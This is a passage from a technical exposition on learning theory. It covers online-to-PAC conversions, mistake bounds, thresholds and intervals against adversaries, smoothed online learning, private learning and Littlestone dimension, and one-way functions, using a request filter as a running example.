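Cycling also requires old examples to stay valid when the hypothesis changes. In the setting that Shao and colleagues studied, they don't, because people adapt their features to the current hypothesis. The learner therefore can't replay the sample or use one test sample to score all the stored hypotheses. The survival test still works because each hypothesis is tested on new people.

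### Two labels

For problems with only two labels, Hanneke found a learner in 2016 that needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. Since the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, this rate is at least as good as that of any conversion from a mistake bound, and for some classes it is much better. No learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

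Hanneke's learner outputs a majority vote of many rules, and Bousquet and colleagues note that for some classes, a learner restricted to a single rule from the class can't match its rate. Picking any rule that fits the sample can multiply the d term in the number of examples needed by log(1/ε). A conversion outputs one of the online learner's own hypotheses, which may be easier to store and run than a majority vote.

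The idea behind the conversions can also help when there is no mistake bound. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) considers learners whose chance of error after t examples is at most d/t. Over n examples, these chances add up to about d · ln n, which would bring back a logarithm. Analyzing just the second half of the sample avoids the logarithm, because the chances there add up to about 0.7d.

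### Many possible outputs

The VC dimension is defined only for two labels, but many systems have thousands of possible outputs. The Littlestone dimension extends easily to these cases if we let the two branches at each point of a mistake tree carry any two different labels. It still equals the best possible mistake bound, and the conversions work unchanged because they depend only on whether each answer was right.

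One theory of how language models learn to reason uses this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) models this as a fixed rule that maps any string to its next token. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of thought, whose last token is the answer. The learner sees random prompts with their full chains and has to predict the answers to new prompts. For rules with Littlestone dimension L, the paper showed that on the order of (L · log T + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, but left open whether longer chains really require more data.

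Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that a learner that sees full chains can predict them with at most L mistakes, however long the chains are. Their learner keeps every rule that fits the chains seen so far. Given a new prompt, it groups these rules by the complete chain each would produce, then predicts the chain produced by the group with the largest Littlestone dimension.

As with two labels, at most one group can have the same dimension as all the remaining rules together. If two groups did, joining their trees would give a tree deeper than that dimension allows. The only new step is choosing the root of the joined tree, which is the string up to the point where the two groups' chains first differ. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and the argument does not depend on T.

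A standard conversion then gives a bound of

O((L + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples, for chains of any length and any number of possible tokens, even infinitely many. If L = 10, the cycling conversion needs 3,392 prompts with their chains for the filter's ε and δ, whether each chain has ten tokens or ten thousand. If the learner sees only the final answers, the mistake bound can grow with log T.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, had already removed the dependence on length for a finite set of tokens, using a different method. Their bound for two tokens uses the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. The Littlestone bound is better when L is smaller than that product, but it can be worse. For example, if the next token depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits, an adversary can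 force on the order of d² mistakes, while the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to d.

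## Averaging, voting or stopping at random

The survival test, the two-stage method and cycling all check a hypothesis before they output it. A shorter conversion leaves out the check and stops the learner at a random moment:

1. Pick a whole number from 0 to n, each with the same probability.
2. Run the learner on that many random examples.
3. Output its current hypothesis.

Hsu (2017), in *Batch learning via online prediction*, credits this method to a 1995 paper by Helmbold and Warmuth. If the learner makes at most M mistakes, the expected error of the output, averaged over all samples and stopping points, is at most M/(n + 1). For the filter, n = 999 gives 10/1,000, or 1%. The run often stops early, so it uses about 500 requests on average.

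### Why a random stop works

Imagine that the learner carries on through n + 1 examples, and let hₜ be the hypothesis it is using when example t arrives. It arrived at hₜ from the first t − 1 examples only, so example t is new to hₜ. The probability that hₜ errs on example t is therefore the same as the probability that it errs on any other fresh example. Averaging over the n + 1 possible stopping points gives

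expected error = (1/(n + 1)) · Σₜ Pr[hₜ errs on example t] = (expected number of mistakes)/(n + 1) ≤ M/(n + 1). ∎

The proof doesn't require the algorithm to be conservative, so it also applies to the original halving algorithm. Only the last step uses the mistake bound. Without realizability, the expected error still equals the expected number of mistakes divided by n + 1, but that number may exceed M.

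### What 95% confidence costs

An expected error of 1% is weaker than the PAC guarantee, which requires an error of at most 1% with 95% probability. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε is at most its average divided by ε. To bring the chance of an error above 1% down to 5%, the designers need an expected error of 0.05%, which takes 19,999 requests.

This method generally takes about M/(εδ) examples. For 99.9% confidence, the designers would need a million requests, while the survival test would need at most 10,142, up from 5,830.

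A better proof would not close this gap, because a random stop can land on a bad hypothesis even when the sample is typical. Suppose a learner's first ten hypotheses each err on slightly more than 1% of inputs and the eleventh is perfect. Each bad hypothesis lasts about 100 rounds, so together they take up about the first 1,000. If the designers choose a stopping point at random from 20,000, they have about a 5% chance of ending up with one of the bad hypotheses, and they have no test that would detect this.

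### Why the latest hypothesis may be the worst

A mistake bound doesn't guarantee that a learner improves steadily, so stopping at random can make sense even though later hypotheses draw on more examples. Suppose we change the filter that starts with all ten features on its list so that it reverses all its answers only in round 1,000. This adds at most one mistake, so the mistake bound rises from 10 to 11.

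If designers train this filter on 999 requests and release the latest hypothesis, they will release the reversed one. Without the reversal, the filter would have an error of at most 1% with 95% probability, because 993 requests are enough for that guarantee. The reversed filter is therefore wrong on at least 99% of requests, also with 95% probability. Stopping at random picks the reversed filter only once in 1,000 runs on average, and the expected error of random stopping is at most 1.1%.

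Making the learner conservative defeats this particular trick. The conservative version restores its saved state after every right answer, so its internal count of rounds goes up only when it errs. It errs at most 11 times, so the count never reaches 1,000.

A conservative learner can still switch to a terrible hypothesis after a mistake. On random data the learner soon errs and replaces it, so the hypothesis does harm only if the run ends before then. A large mistake bound can make this more likely than it sounds. Let M be 1,000 and n be a million. Suppose the first 333 hypotheses each err on 333 inputs in a million, and the next 667 are wrong on every input. The 333rd mistake then usually comes near the end of the run, and the run has about a 0.5% chance of ending on one of the 667 terrible hypotheses. The expected error of the last hypothesis is therefore about 0.5%, five times what random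 stopping guarantees.

### Letting the hypotheses vote

The designers can keep all the hypotheses instead of picking one, and take a majority vote on each request. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses are wrong, so a randomly picked one would be wrong with probability at least one half. The vote therefore errs at most twice as often as a random pick. Its expected error is at most 2% after 999 requests and at most 1% after 1,999.

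The factor of two arises in the worst case, when the wrong hypotheses err on the same inputs and narrowly win the vote. If they err on different inputs, the others outvote them and the majority may be right on every input. The filter that reverses its answers in round 1,000 has only one of the thousand votes, so the others can outvote it.

Voting takes little storage and computation when the learner is conservative, because such a learner uses at most M + 1 different hypotheses. The designers can store each one once and weight its vote by the number of rounds it lasted. The filter needs at most eleven lists and eleven weights.

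Freund and Schapire proposed the *voted perceptron* in 1999. Each boundary's vote is weighted by the number of rounds it lasted before making a mistake, so one that classified hundreds of examples correctly far outweighs one that failed immediately. A variant that needs less computation averages the numbers that define the boundaries to produce a single boundary. Hsu describes this as an approximation to the vote, though in some cases it provably does at least as well as a boundary picked at random.

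### Mistakes as a fair game

Voting also removes the risk of stopping at a bad moment. So does drawing a new hypothesis at random for every request, because the released filter's error is then the average error of all the hypotheses in the run. We still have to show that this average is small with high probability, not just in expectation.

Let eₜ be the error of hₜ, and let mₜ be 1 if hₜ errs on example t and 0 otherwise. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, mₜ equals 1 with probability eₜ, so the difference eₜ − mₜ is zero on average. These differences form a *martingale difference sequence*, like the winnings from each round of a fair game where the player sets each stake after seeing the earlier results. Over many rounds, their sum stays small compared with the number of rounds, so the average error stays close to the number of mistakes divided by n.

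Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile developed this argument in a 2004 paper. How close the two quantities stay depends on which inequality one uses. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error ≤ M/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The square root shrinks slowly and soon outweighs the first term. For the filter, this bound reaches 1% only after about 17,000 requests.

Azuma–Hoeffding is pessimistic here because it allows for every round to be as unpredictable as the toss of a fair coin. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads typically strays from its average by about 50. If a filter errs on one request in 1,000, its number of mistakes over 10,000 requests typically strays by only about 3. Freedman's inequality takes this into account by using the variance of each round, which is at most eₜ. For any η between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, it gives, with probability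 at least 1 − δ,

Σ(eₜ − mₜ) ≤ η · Σeₜ + ln(1/δ)/η.

The sum of the errors now appears on both sides. Setting η = 1/2 and collecting it on the left gives

average error ≤ (2M + 4 ln(1/δ))/n.

The bound no longer has a square root, and all of it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* contains a similar inequality with better constants. The table shows how many requests the filter needs for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. The vote needs more requests because its error may be twice the average.

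| Inequality | New random pick for each request | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | about 17,000 | about 64,000 |
| Freedman, η = 1/2 | 3,199 | 6,397 |
| Version with better constants | 1,986 | 3,971 |

The designers can also replace M with the number of mistakes they observed. If the filter makes only three mistakes on 1,986 requests, the last inequality limits the average error to about 0.5%. This works even without a known mistake bound or a rule that fits the data. Hsu calls the technique *progressive validation* and traces it to Blum, Kalai and Langford in 1999. The designers use each request first to test the current hypothesis and then to train the next one, so they need no separate test sample.

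### From mistakes to regret

When no rule in the class fits the data, theorists replace the mistake bound with a bound on *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. The martingale argument carries over. Kakade, in *Online to Batch Conversions*, subtracts the best rule's fluctuations from the learner's and applies Azuma–Hoeffding to the difference. If the best rule has error L* and the learner's regret after n rounds is R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

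average error ≤ L* + R/n + 2√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Regret usually grows with n, unlike a mistake bound. For a finite class C, a standard randomized learner that gives more weight to rules with better records has an expected regret of at most √(n · ln|C|/2). If the best list of forbidden features errs on 2% of requests, the designers need about 34,700 requests to get an expected error of at most 3%. In the realizable case, 999 were enough for an expected error of 1%. Halving the permitted excess over the best rule quadruples the number of requests they need.

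Kakade's result also covers other ways of scoring predictions. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the loss of the averaged parameters is at most the average of the losses, so the designers can release one averaged model instead of voting. A count of errors isn't convex, and neither is the usual training loss of a neural network as a function of its weights.

Low regret is also hard to achieve. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, point out that a learner can guarantee it against every rule only if the class is limited in some measure such as the VC dimension, and that the computation is often infeasible. They instead use online learning to bound the gap between the training error and the true error of a model produced by some other algorithm. They define a game in which each model's penalty in a round is its loss on one training example minus its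 true average loss. Any model chosen before the example arrives has an expected penalty of zero, so an online learner's total penalty is also zero in expectation. But a model that has overfitted, meaning that it does much better on the training data than on new data, has a total far below zero. If some online learner has small regret against the trained model, that model's total can't be far below zero either, so its gap must be small. The proof requires only that such a learner exist, so nobody has to run it.

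### Leaving out the early rounds

Early hypotheses draw on few examples, but leaving them out of the average doesn't improve the guarantee when the mistake bound is fixed, because all M mistakes might fall in the rest of the run. Leaving them out helps when the number of mistakes keeps growing, because using only the second half of the run can then remove a factor of ln n.

*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* uses this idea to prove a high-probability bound, although its theorem drops only the first quarter of the run. For a two-label class with VC dimension d, the average error of the remaining hypotheses is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

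4.82 · (d + ln(2/δ))/n.

The martingale argument above links the average error to the number of mistakes in those rounds. No mistake bound limits this number, so the new step is to show that it is small with high probability. The proof treats the sample as a fixed set in random order and works backwards from the last example. The learner's predictions must not depend on the order of its training examples. It must also have a *leave-one-out* guarantee, meaning that it makes at most d mistakes in total when it predicts each example in a set after training on all the others. Each of the first t examples is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a mistake in round t is at most d/t. This holds whatever happened in later rounds, so the proof can add up the chances as it would for independent coin tosses.

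A majority vote doubles the constant to 9.64. For VC dimension 10 and the filter's ε and δ, about 13,200 examples are enough, even if an adversary could force infinitely many mistakes. Conversions that need a conservative learner may not be available here, because nobody knows how to make a learner conservative when its mistakes are limited only on average.

### Learning without hearing about mistakes

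Another advantage of random stopping is that the learner doesn't need to know when it has erred. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a problem where this matters in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, though a question may have many others. If the learner's answer differs from the one shown, it can't tell whether it was wrong. The researchers argue that developers face this problem when they fine-tune a language model on expert answers, since a maths problem may have millions of valid solutions.

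Here a rule specifies which answers to each question are correct, and the learner knows a finite class R that contains the true rule. Picking any rule that fits the data no longer works. Suppose only the answer 0 is correct under one rule, and both 0 and 1 are correct under another. If the first rule is true, every demonstrated answer is 0, so both rules fit any number of demonstrations. A learner that picks the second rule may answer 1 to every new question and always be wrong. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the standard objective in fine-tuning, can fail in the same way.

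Their online learner starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. It answers each question with the answer that has the greatest total weight of rules accepting it. After seeing the demonstration, it makes two changes:

- It drops every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer.
- It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that accept only the demonstrated answer weigh no more than those that accept only the learner's. Doubling the first group therefore adds no more weight than removing the second takes away. Each time the learner errs, the true rule doubles in weight, because it accepts the demonstration and rejects the learner's answer. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|. So M ≤ log₂|R|,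 which allows at most ten mistakes for 1,024 rules. Without the doubling, a majority vote of the rules that fit the demonstrations might make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

The survival test can't use this mistake bound, because it must reset its counter after each mistake and nobody reports the mistakes. Cycling has the same problem, since it stops only after a pass with no mistakes. Joshi and colleagues instead pick a random stopping point for each new question, and use Freedman's inequality to show that on the order of (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations are enough. With 1,024 rules and the filter's ε and δ, the sharpest inequality in the table again gives 1,986 demonstrations. The main obstacle is computation, since a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a model.

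If the demonstrator sometimes gives wrong answers, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer, but that on the order of 1/ε is enough if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that may give two answers can give both, but a learner that gives only one needs many examples to find out which is slightly more common.

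*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the result for correct demonstrations to infinite classes. It defines a version of the Littlestone dimension that equals the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee when it isn't told about them. The online learner is then converted by picking one of the hypotheses from its run at random. If the dimension is L, on the order of (L + log(1/(εδ)))/ε demonstrations are enough.

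They also found that the step from mistakes to regret can fail here. In one example, a single question has three possible answers, and each of three rules accepts a different pair of them. If one of the rules is true, the learner needs to make only one mistake. If none has to be true, an adversary can show the learner a random answer each round and declare the learner's most likely answer wrong. When the learner sees only these demonstrations, its regret after T rounds is at least T/9, so its average error never approaches that of the best rule. If it also hears whether its own answer was right, its regret can grow as slowly as √(T log T), and if it sees every correct answer, its regret can stay below 1.6 for any number of rounds.

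## Thresholds on a line: easy from random examples, impossible against an adversary

The conversions turn a mistake bound into a PAC guarantee, but no general method does the reverse. The standard counterexample involves a single unknown number, the threshold.

Suppose a separate program gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the filter should refuse every request that scores at or above some cut-off the designers don't know. Each possible cut-off gives one rule, called a *threshold*, so the concept class is now infinite.

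### 300 random scores are enough

The designers collect m random scores with correct labels and use the lowest refused score as their cut-off. If the sample contains no refused score, they allow everything. This filter never wrongly refuses a request, because its cut-off is never below the true one. It makes mistakes only on scores between the two cut-offs.

Now start at the true cut-off and move up until the scores passed have a total probability of ε. If there is less than ε above the true cut-off, the filter's error is below ε whatever the sample contains. Otherwise, one example in this stretch is enough to bring the filter's cut-off inside it and its error down to ε or less. The chance that all m examples miss the stretch is at most

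(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm),

which is at most δ when m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ). For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 examples. ∎

The formula doesn't depend on the number of rules, and it holds for any distribution. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues checked the result by computer in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019). They worked with the mirror image of this class, where the learner takes the highest positive example as its cut-off (*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, 2020).

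### An adversary who never runs out of questions

An adversary can make any filter on the same class err on every request. It starts with a score of 0.5. If the filter refuses the request, the adversary says the filter should have allowed it, so the cut-off must be above 0.5. The next score is 0.75. If the filter allows that request, the adversary says the filter should have refused it, which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next score is 0.625.

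After t rounds, the filter has made t mistakes, and every cut-off in an interval of width 2⁻ᵗ still fits all the answers. The adversary can always ask about the midpoint of that interval, so no finite mistake bound exists. Unlimited computing time doesn't help the filter, though limits on computing time create a separate gap between the two models.

The plan can be drawn as a mistake tree with 0.5 at the root, 0.25 and 0.75 on the next level, and so on to any depth. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite. The VC dimension is only 1, as it was for the four filters of increasing strictness.

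The adversary also defeats learners that randomize their predictions. If it picks each label by a fair coin toss, any learner errs half the time on average, and some threshold still fits all the labels.

Any class on which an adversary can force mistakes without limit, meaning any class with infinite Littlestone dimension, contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds. A class *contains k thresholds* if it has k inputs and k rules such that the first rule labels all the inputs as 1, the second labels all but the first input as 1, the third labels all but the first two as 1, and so on. In *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) use a theorem by the logician Saharon Shelah, which implies that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains k thresholds for every k.

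Many common classes contain such lists, including straight-line boundaries in the plane. The perceptron's mistake bound is consistent with this because it requires a margin of γ, which keeps the adversary from asking about points too close to the boundary. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) point out in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that rules defined by polynomial equations of a fixed degree have a finite Littlestone dimension, but replacing the equations with inequalities can make it infinite.

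### Twenty mistakes on a million scores

A computer stores scores with finitely many digits, so the adversary eventually runs out of midpoints. With 1,048,575 possible scores, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 thresholds, one for each score and one that allows everything. Halving makes at most 20 mistakes. The adversary can force all 20 because asking about the middle score always leaves half of the remaining thresholds, whichever label is right.

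In general, the best mistake bound for c thresholds is log₂ c, rounded down. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) credit this result to Maass and Turán and show that, when c is a power of two, a learner that tosses coins can halve the expected number of mistakes, to 10 in this case.

The random-example bound is still 300. Each extra binary digit in the scores raises the mistake bound by one but doesn't change the number of random examples needed. The conversions are therefore wasteful here, since with M = 20, cycling needs 6,185 examples to reach the same guarantee that using the lowest refused score gives after 300.

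### Two cut-offs instead of one

Daga and Ramu's main result is about intervals. An alarm on a machine, for instance, might sound when a reading falls inside a certain band. If there are m possible readings, the class consists of every run of consecutive readings, plus the empty one. Theorists had known only that the best mistake bound grows in proportion to log m. Daga and Ramu proved that for m ≥ 3 it is exactly the larger of

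2⌊log₂(4(m + 1)/7)⌋ and 2⌊log₂(2(m + 1)/5)⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They also checked the formula in the proof-checking language Lean. For 1,048,575 readings, the two expressions give 38 and 37, so the answer is 38.

The obvious learner does slightly worse. It predicts "no alarm" until it sees a reading inside the band, then runs a binary search for each end. The adversary starts with the middle reading and declares it inside the band, so the learner makes one mistake. Each end then has 2¹⁹ possible positions, so the adversary can force 19 mistakes in each search, for a total of 39. An optimal learner predicts "alarm" on the middle reading, even though it has not yet seen an alarm. If that is right, it can make at most 38 mistakes. If it is wrong, the band must lie on one side of the middle, and the learner can make at most 37 more.

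Learning from random examples is again much easier. The designers can use the smallest band that contains every positive example. If they allow an error of ε/2 at each end, then by the earlier argument (2/ε) · ln(2/δ) examples are enough, or 738.

| Class | VC dimension | Random examples for ε = 1%, δ = 5% | Best mistake bound, 1,048,575 values | Best mistake bound, all numbers from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
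| One cut-off | 1 | 300 | 20 | none |
| One band | 2 | 738 | 38 | none |

For rules made of up to j separate bands, once m is at least 4j, doubling m + 1 adds exactly 2j mistakes, one for each boundary.

Daga and Ramu also ran both interval learners on random data, with a random band and the readings in random order. With 4,095 readings, the optimal learner made 10.96 mistakes on average and the obvious one made 8.04, even though the optimal learner has the better worst case, 22 mistakes rather than 23.

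### The regions that a PAC guarantee ignores

When requests are random, the filter that uses the lowest refused score so far as its threshold errs on request t only if that request has the lowest score of all those it should have refused up to then. Each of the first t requests is equally likely to have that lowest score, so the chance of a mistake is at most 1/t. Over a million random requests, this adds up to at most 14.4 mistakes on average, whereas an adversary can force a mistake on every one of a million requests.

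After a few hundred random examples, the scores that the filter might still get wrong have a total probability of around 1% or less. Random requests rarely land there, so a PAC guarantee can still hold. The adversary sends every request there, and each answer leaves a smaller region where it can do the same again. More random examples shrink the region without eliminating it. A PAC guarantee therefore can't be converted back into a mistake bound, because it allows errors on any set of inputs with probability below ε, while a mistake bound covers all inputs, however improbable.

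Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, turned this observation into an exact condition. In each round of their model, the adversary picks a distribution from a permitted set, and the input is drawn at random from it. The adversary is unrestricted if the set contains every distribution, and the inputs are ordinary random data if it contains only one.

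To keep causing errors at a rate of ε, the adversary needs a distribution that gives probability at least ε to the useful inputs, those where either label would let it continue. Suppose it can use only the uniform distribution on scores from 0 to 1, with ε = 1%. It needs a remaining interval at least 1% wide to play one round. It needs 3% to play two, because the useful scores take up 1% and each must leave at least 1% on both sides. Three, four, five and six rounds require 7%, 15%, 31% and 63%. Seven would require 127%, so the adversary can play at most six.

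Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that a learner can bring its average regret to zero exactly when, for every ε, the number of such rounds is limited. For a single distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the limit is at most on the order of d · log(2d/ε). If all distributions are allowed, the limit is the Littlestone dimension.

### Adversaries with imperfect aim

A natural restriction is that the adversary can't concentrate on tiny regions. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed a model of this kind, with thresholds as an example of what it might make learnable. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, use the following definition. A distribution D is *σ-smooth* if, for every set of inputs A,

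D(A) ≤ U(A)/σ,

where U is the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, the adversary can make a set of inputs at most ten times as likely as it would be under uniform draws. It may still pick a new distribution every round, after seeing everything that has happened.

For thresholds, a short calculation shows why this helps. Let the filter refuse a score in the remaining interval if it is at or above the midpoint, and allow it otherwise. Each mistake then at least halves the interval. After k mistakes its width is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the next score lands in it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ/σ. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at most

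k + T · 2⁻ᵏ/σ

for any k. With σ = 0.1, a million rounds and k = 24, that is fewer than 25 mistakes. Doubling the number of rounds adds about one more. So smoothness doesn't bring back a finite mistake bound, but it makes mistakes increasingly rare.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended this to every class with a finite VC dimension d, even when no rule fits the data. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

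√(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))) + d · ln(T/(dσ)),

and for some classes no learner can do much better.

The learner in their proof replaces the infinite class with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every rule agrees with some representative on all but a tiny share of uniform inputs. It then runs a standard low-regret method on the finite set. The hard part is to show that the adversary can't steer its inputs into the small regions of disagreement. Standard VC arguments would prove this if the inputs were independent, but here each input may depend on all the earlier ones.

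The solution is to treat the adversary's inputs as part of a larger collection of independent ones. One can sample from a σ-smooth distribution by drawing uniform inputs and accepting each with probability proportional to the distribution's density at that input. On average, this accepts a fraction σ of the draws. With σ = 0.1, 160 uniform draws per round give a 95% chance of at least one acceptance in every one of a million rounds. All the adversary's inputs then belong to a collection of 160 million independent uniform draws. Few of these draws fall in any small region of disagreement, so few of the adversary's inputs can fall there.

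Smoothness models measurement error and natural variation reasonably well, but deliberate attacks less well. An attacker who can send a filter one exact prompt isn't smooth unless that prompt already has substantial probability under the uniform distribution. The reference distribution doesn't have to be uniform, but most earlier methods needed to know something about it. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) identifies this requirement as a limit on their use. Blanchard and Kpotufe showed that a learner doesn't need this knowledge for linear boundaries.

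Other restrictions can work too. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) assumes that the learner has an approximate simulator of the whole input sequence. This allows inputs to depend strongly on one another but, unlike smoothed learning, generally doesn't allow adversarial labels. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes either smoothness or a finite Littlestone dimension to avoid irreparable mistakes.

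### Learners that hide each example

Another way to get back to a mistake bound is to strengthen the PAC learner instead of weakening the adversary. The extra requirement comes from privacy research. A randomized learner A is *differentially private* with parameters a and b if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ eᵃ · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + b.

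Typically, a is about 0.1 and b is much smaller than one divided by the sample size. Changing one person's data then changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, plus a negligible amount, so someone who inspects the released filter can learn very little about whether a particular request was in the training data.

Alon and colleagues proved that a class has a private PAC learner only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, and Bun and colleagues proved the converse.

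The threshold learner from the start of this section isn't private, because it publishes one person's exact score. Adding random noise to the cut-off doesn't always solve this, because the scores might all lie within a billionth of one another, and the noise would then be much larger than the differences between them.

To show that no other method works on an infinite set of scores, Alon and colleagues consider any private learner that uses m examples. By Ramsey's theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large structures, any sufficiently large set of scores has a large subset on which the learner's chance of refusing a new score depends almost entirely on how many training scores are lower. Because the learner is accurate, this chance must rise from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3 along the line, so it jumps by at least an amount on the order of 1/m at one of the m examples.

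If that example moves through a wide gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it, so the learner's output reveals information about the example's position. Privacy limits the number of positions the output can distinguish to roughly 2^(m²), so a larger set of scores requires a larger m. The resulting lower bound on m for n scores is proportional to log\* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. This grows extremely slowly, and log\* n is 5 both for our million scores and for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ scores. But it has no upper limit, so no private learner exists for infinitely many scores. Shelah's theorem extends this result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension.

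In the other direction, Bun and colleagues start from a learner that makes at most d mistakes and look for a hypothesis it outputs often, even on entirely new samples. As in the survival test, the learner's hypothesis must be right everywhere after d mistakes. So if the learner often makes all d mistakes on a random sample, it often outputs the true rule.

If the learner usually makes d − 1 mistakes, the method runs it on two separate samples. If the two resulting hypotheses often agree, the learner already outputs some hypothesis frequently. Otherwise, the method picks an input on which they differ, chooses its label by a coin toss, and gives the labeled input to the run that predicted the other label. This forces one more mistake. The label is correct half the time, and the learner then has the true rule. When the learner usually makes fewer mistakes, the same method needs more coin tosses,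 up to about 2ᵈ, and all of them must give correct labels.

Once some hypothesis is frequent, privacy is fairly easy to add. A private algorithm runs the learner on many separate samples and counts how often each hypothesis appears. One person's example affects only one run, so it barely changes the counts. The algorithm then privately releases a short list of the frequent hypotheses and uses a private test on fresh data to pick a good one.

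Because of the coin tosses, this first construction needs a number of examples that is doubly exponential in d. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced it to the order of d · log d for fixed accuracy and privacy. For some classes this is still far more than necessary. Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Privately Learning Thresholds*, found a private learner for thresholds on n scores that needs only about (log\* n)² examples, and *~Optimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2022) reduced this to the lower bound, apart from lower-order terms. It remains open whether every class has a private learner whose sample size depends only on its VC dimension and log\* d.

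The existence of a private learner implies that the mistake bound is finite, but this efficiency means the bound may still be enormous. For 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ scores, log\* n is the same as for a million, but the best mistake bound is 65,536 instead of 20.

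## Strings that can be predicted forwards but not backwards

Writing down one of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ scores takes 65,536 bits, so a mistake bound of 65,536 is one mistake per bit. Similarly, when inputs are strings of n bits, a class with VC dimension d contains at most about 2^(nd) different rules, so halving makes at most about nd mistakes. If the number of random examples a class requires is *polynomial* in n, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, then so is its mistake bound.

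The reverse conversion therefore seems to work for inputs that a computer can store, but halving is too slow when there are many rules, because it checks every remaining rule before each prediction. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules, a computer that checked a billion billion rules per second would need about 40,000 years to make the first prediction.

The conversions from online to PAC learning turn a fast online learner into a fast PAC learner. In the late 1980s, theorists wondered whether a fast PAC learner could always be turned into a fast online learner. Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, proved that it can't if one-way functions exist, a result first announced in 1990. Blum constructed a concept class that a PAC learner can learn in polynomial time, but on which an adversary can make any polynomial-time online learner err about half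 the time.

Here, a PAC learner is fast if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. An online learner is fast if it makes a polynomial number of mistakes and takes polynomial time in each round. Servedio also requires a fast PAC learner to output a hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. Otherwise the learner could output its sample with instructions to find a rule that fits the examples and apply it, leaving the search to the user.

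### Functions that are hard to reverse

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. P ≠ NP means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this a "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP.

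Given a one-way function, cryptographers can build a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program G that takes a random string of k bits, called the seed, and returns a longer string, here 2k bits, that looks random. No polynomial-time test can do much better than guessing whether a string came from G or from 2k coin tosses. More exactly, the test's chance of answering "G" differs between the two cases by at most an amount that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. A test with unlimited time could try all 2ᵏ seeds and see whether any produces the string.

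### A tree grown from a secret seed

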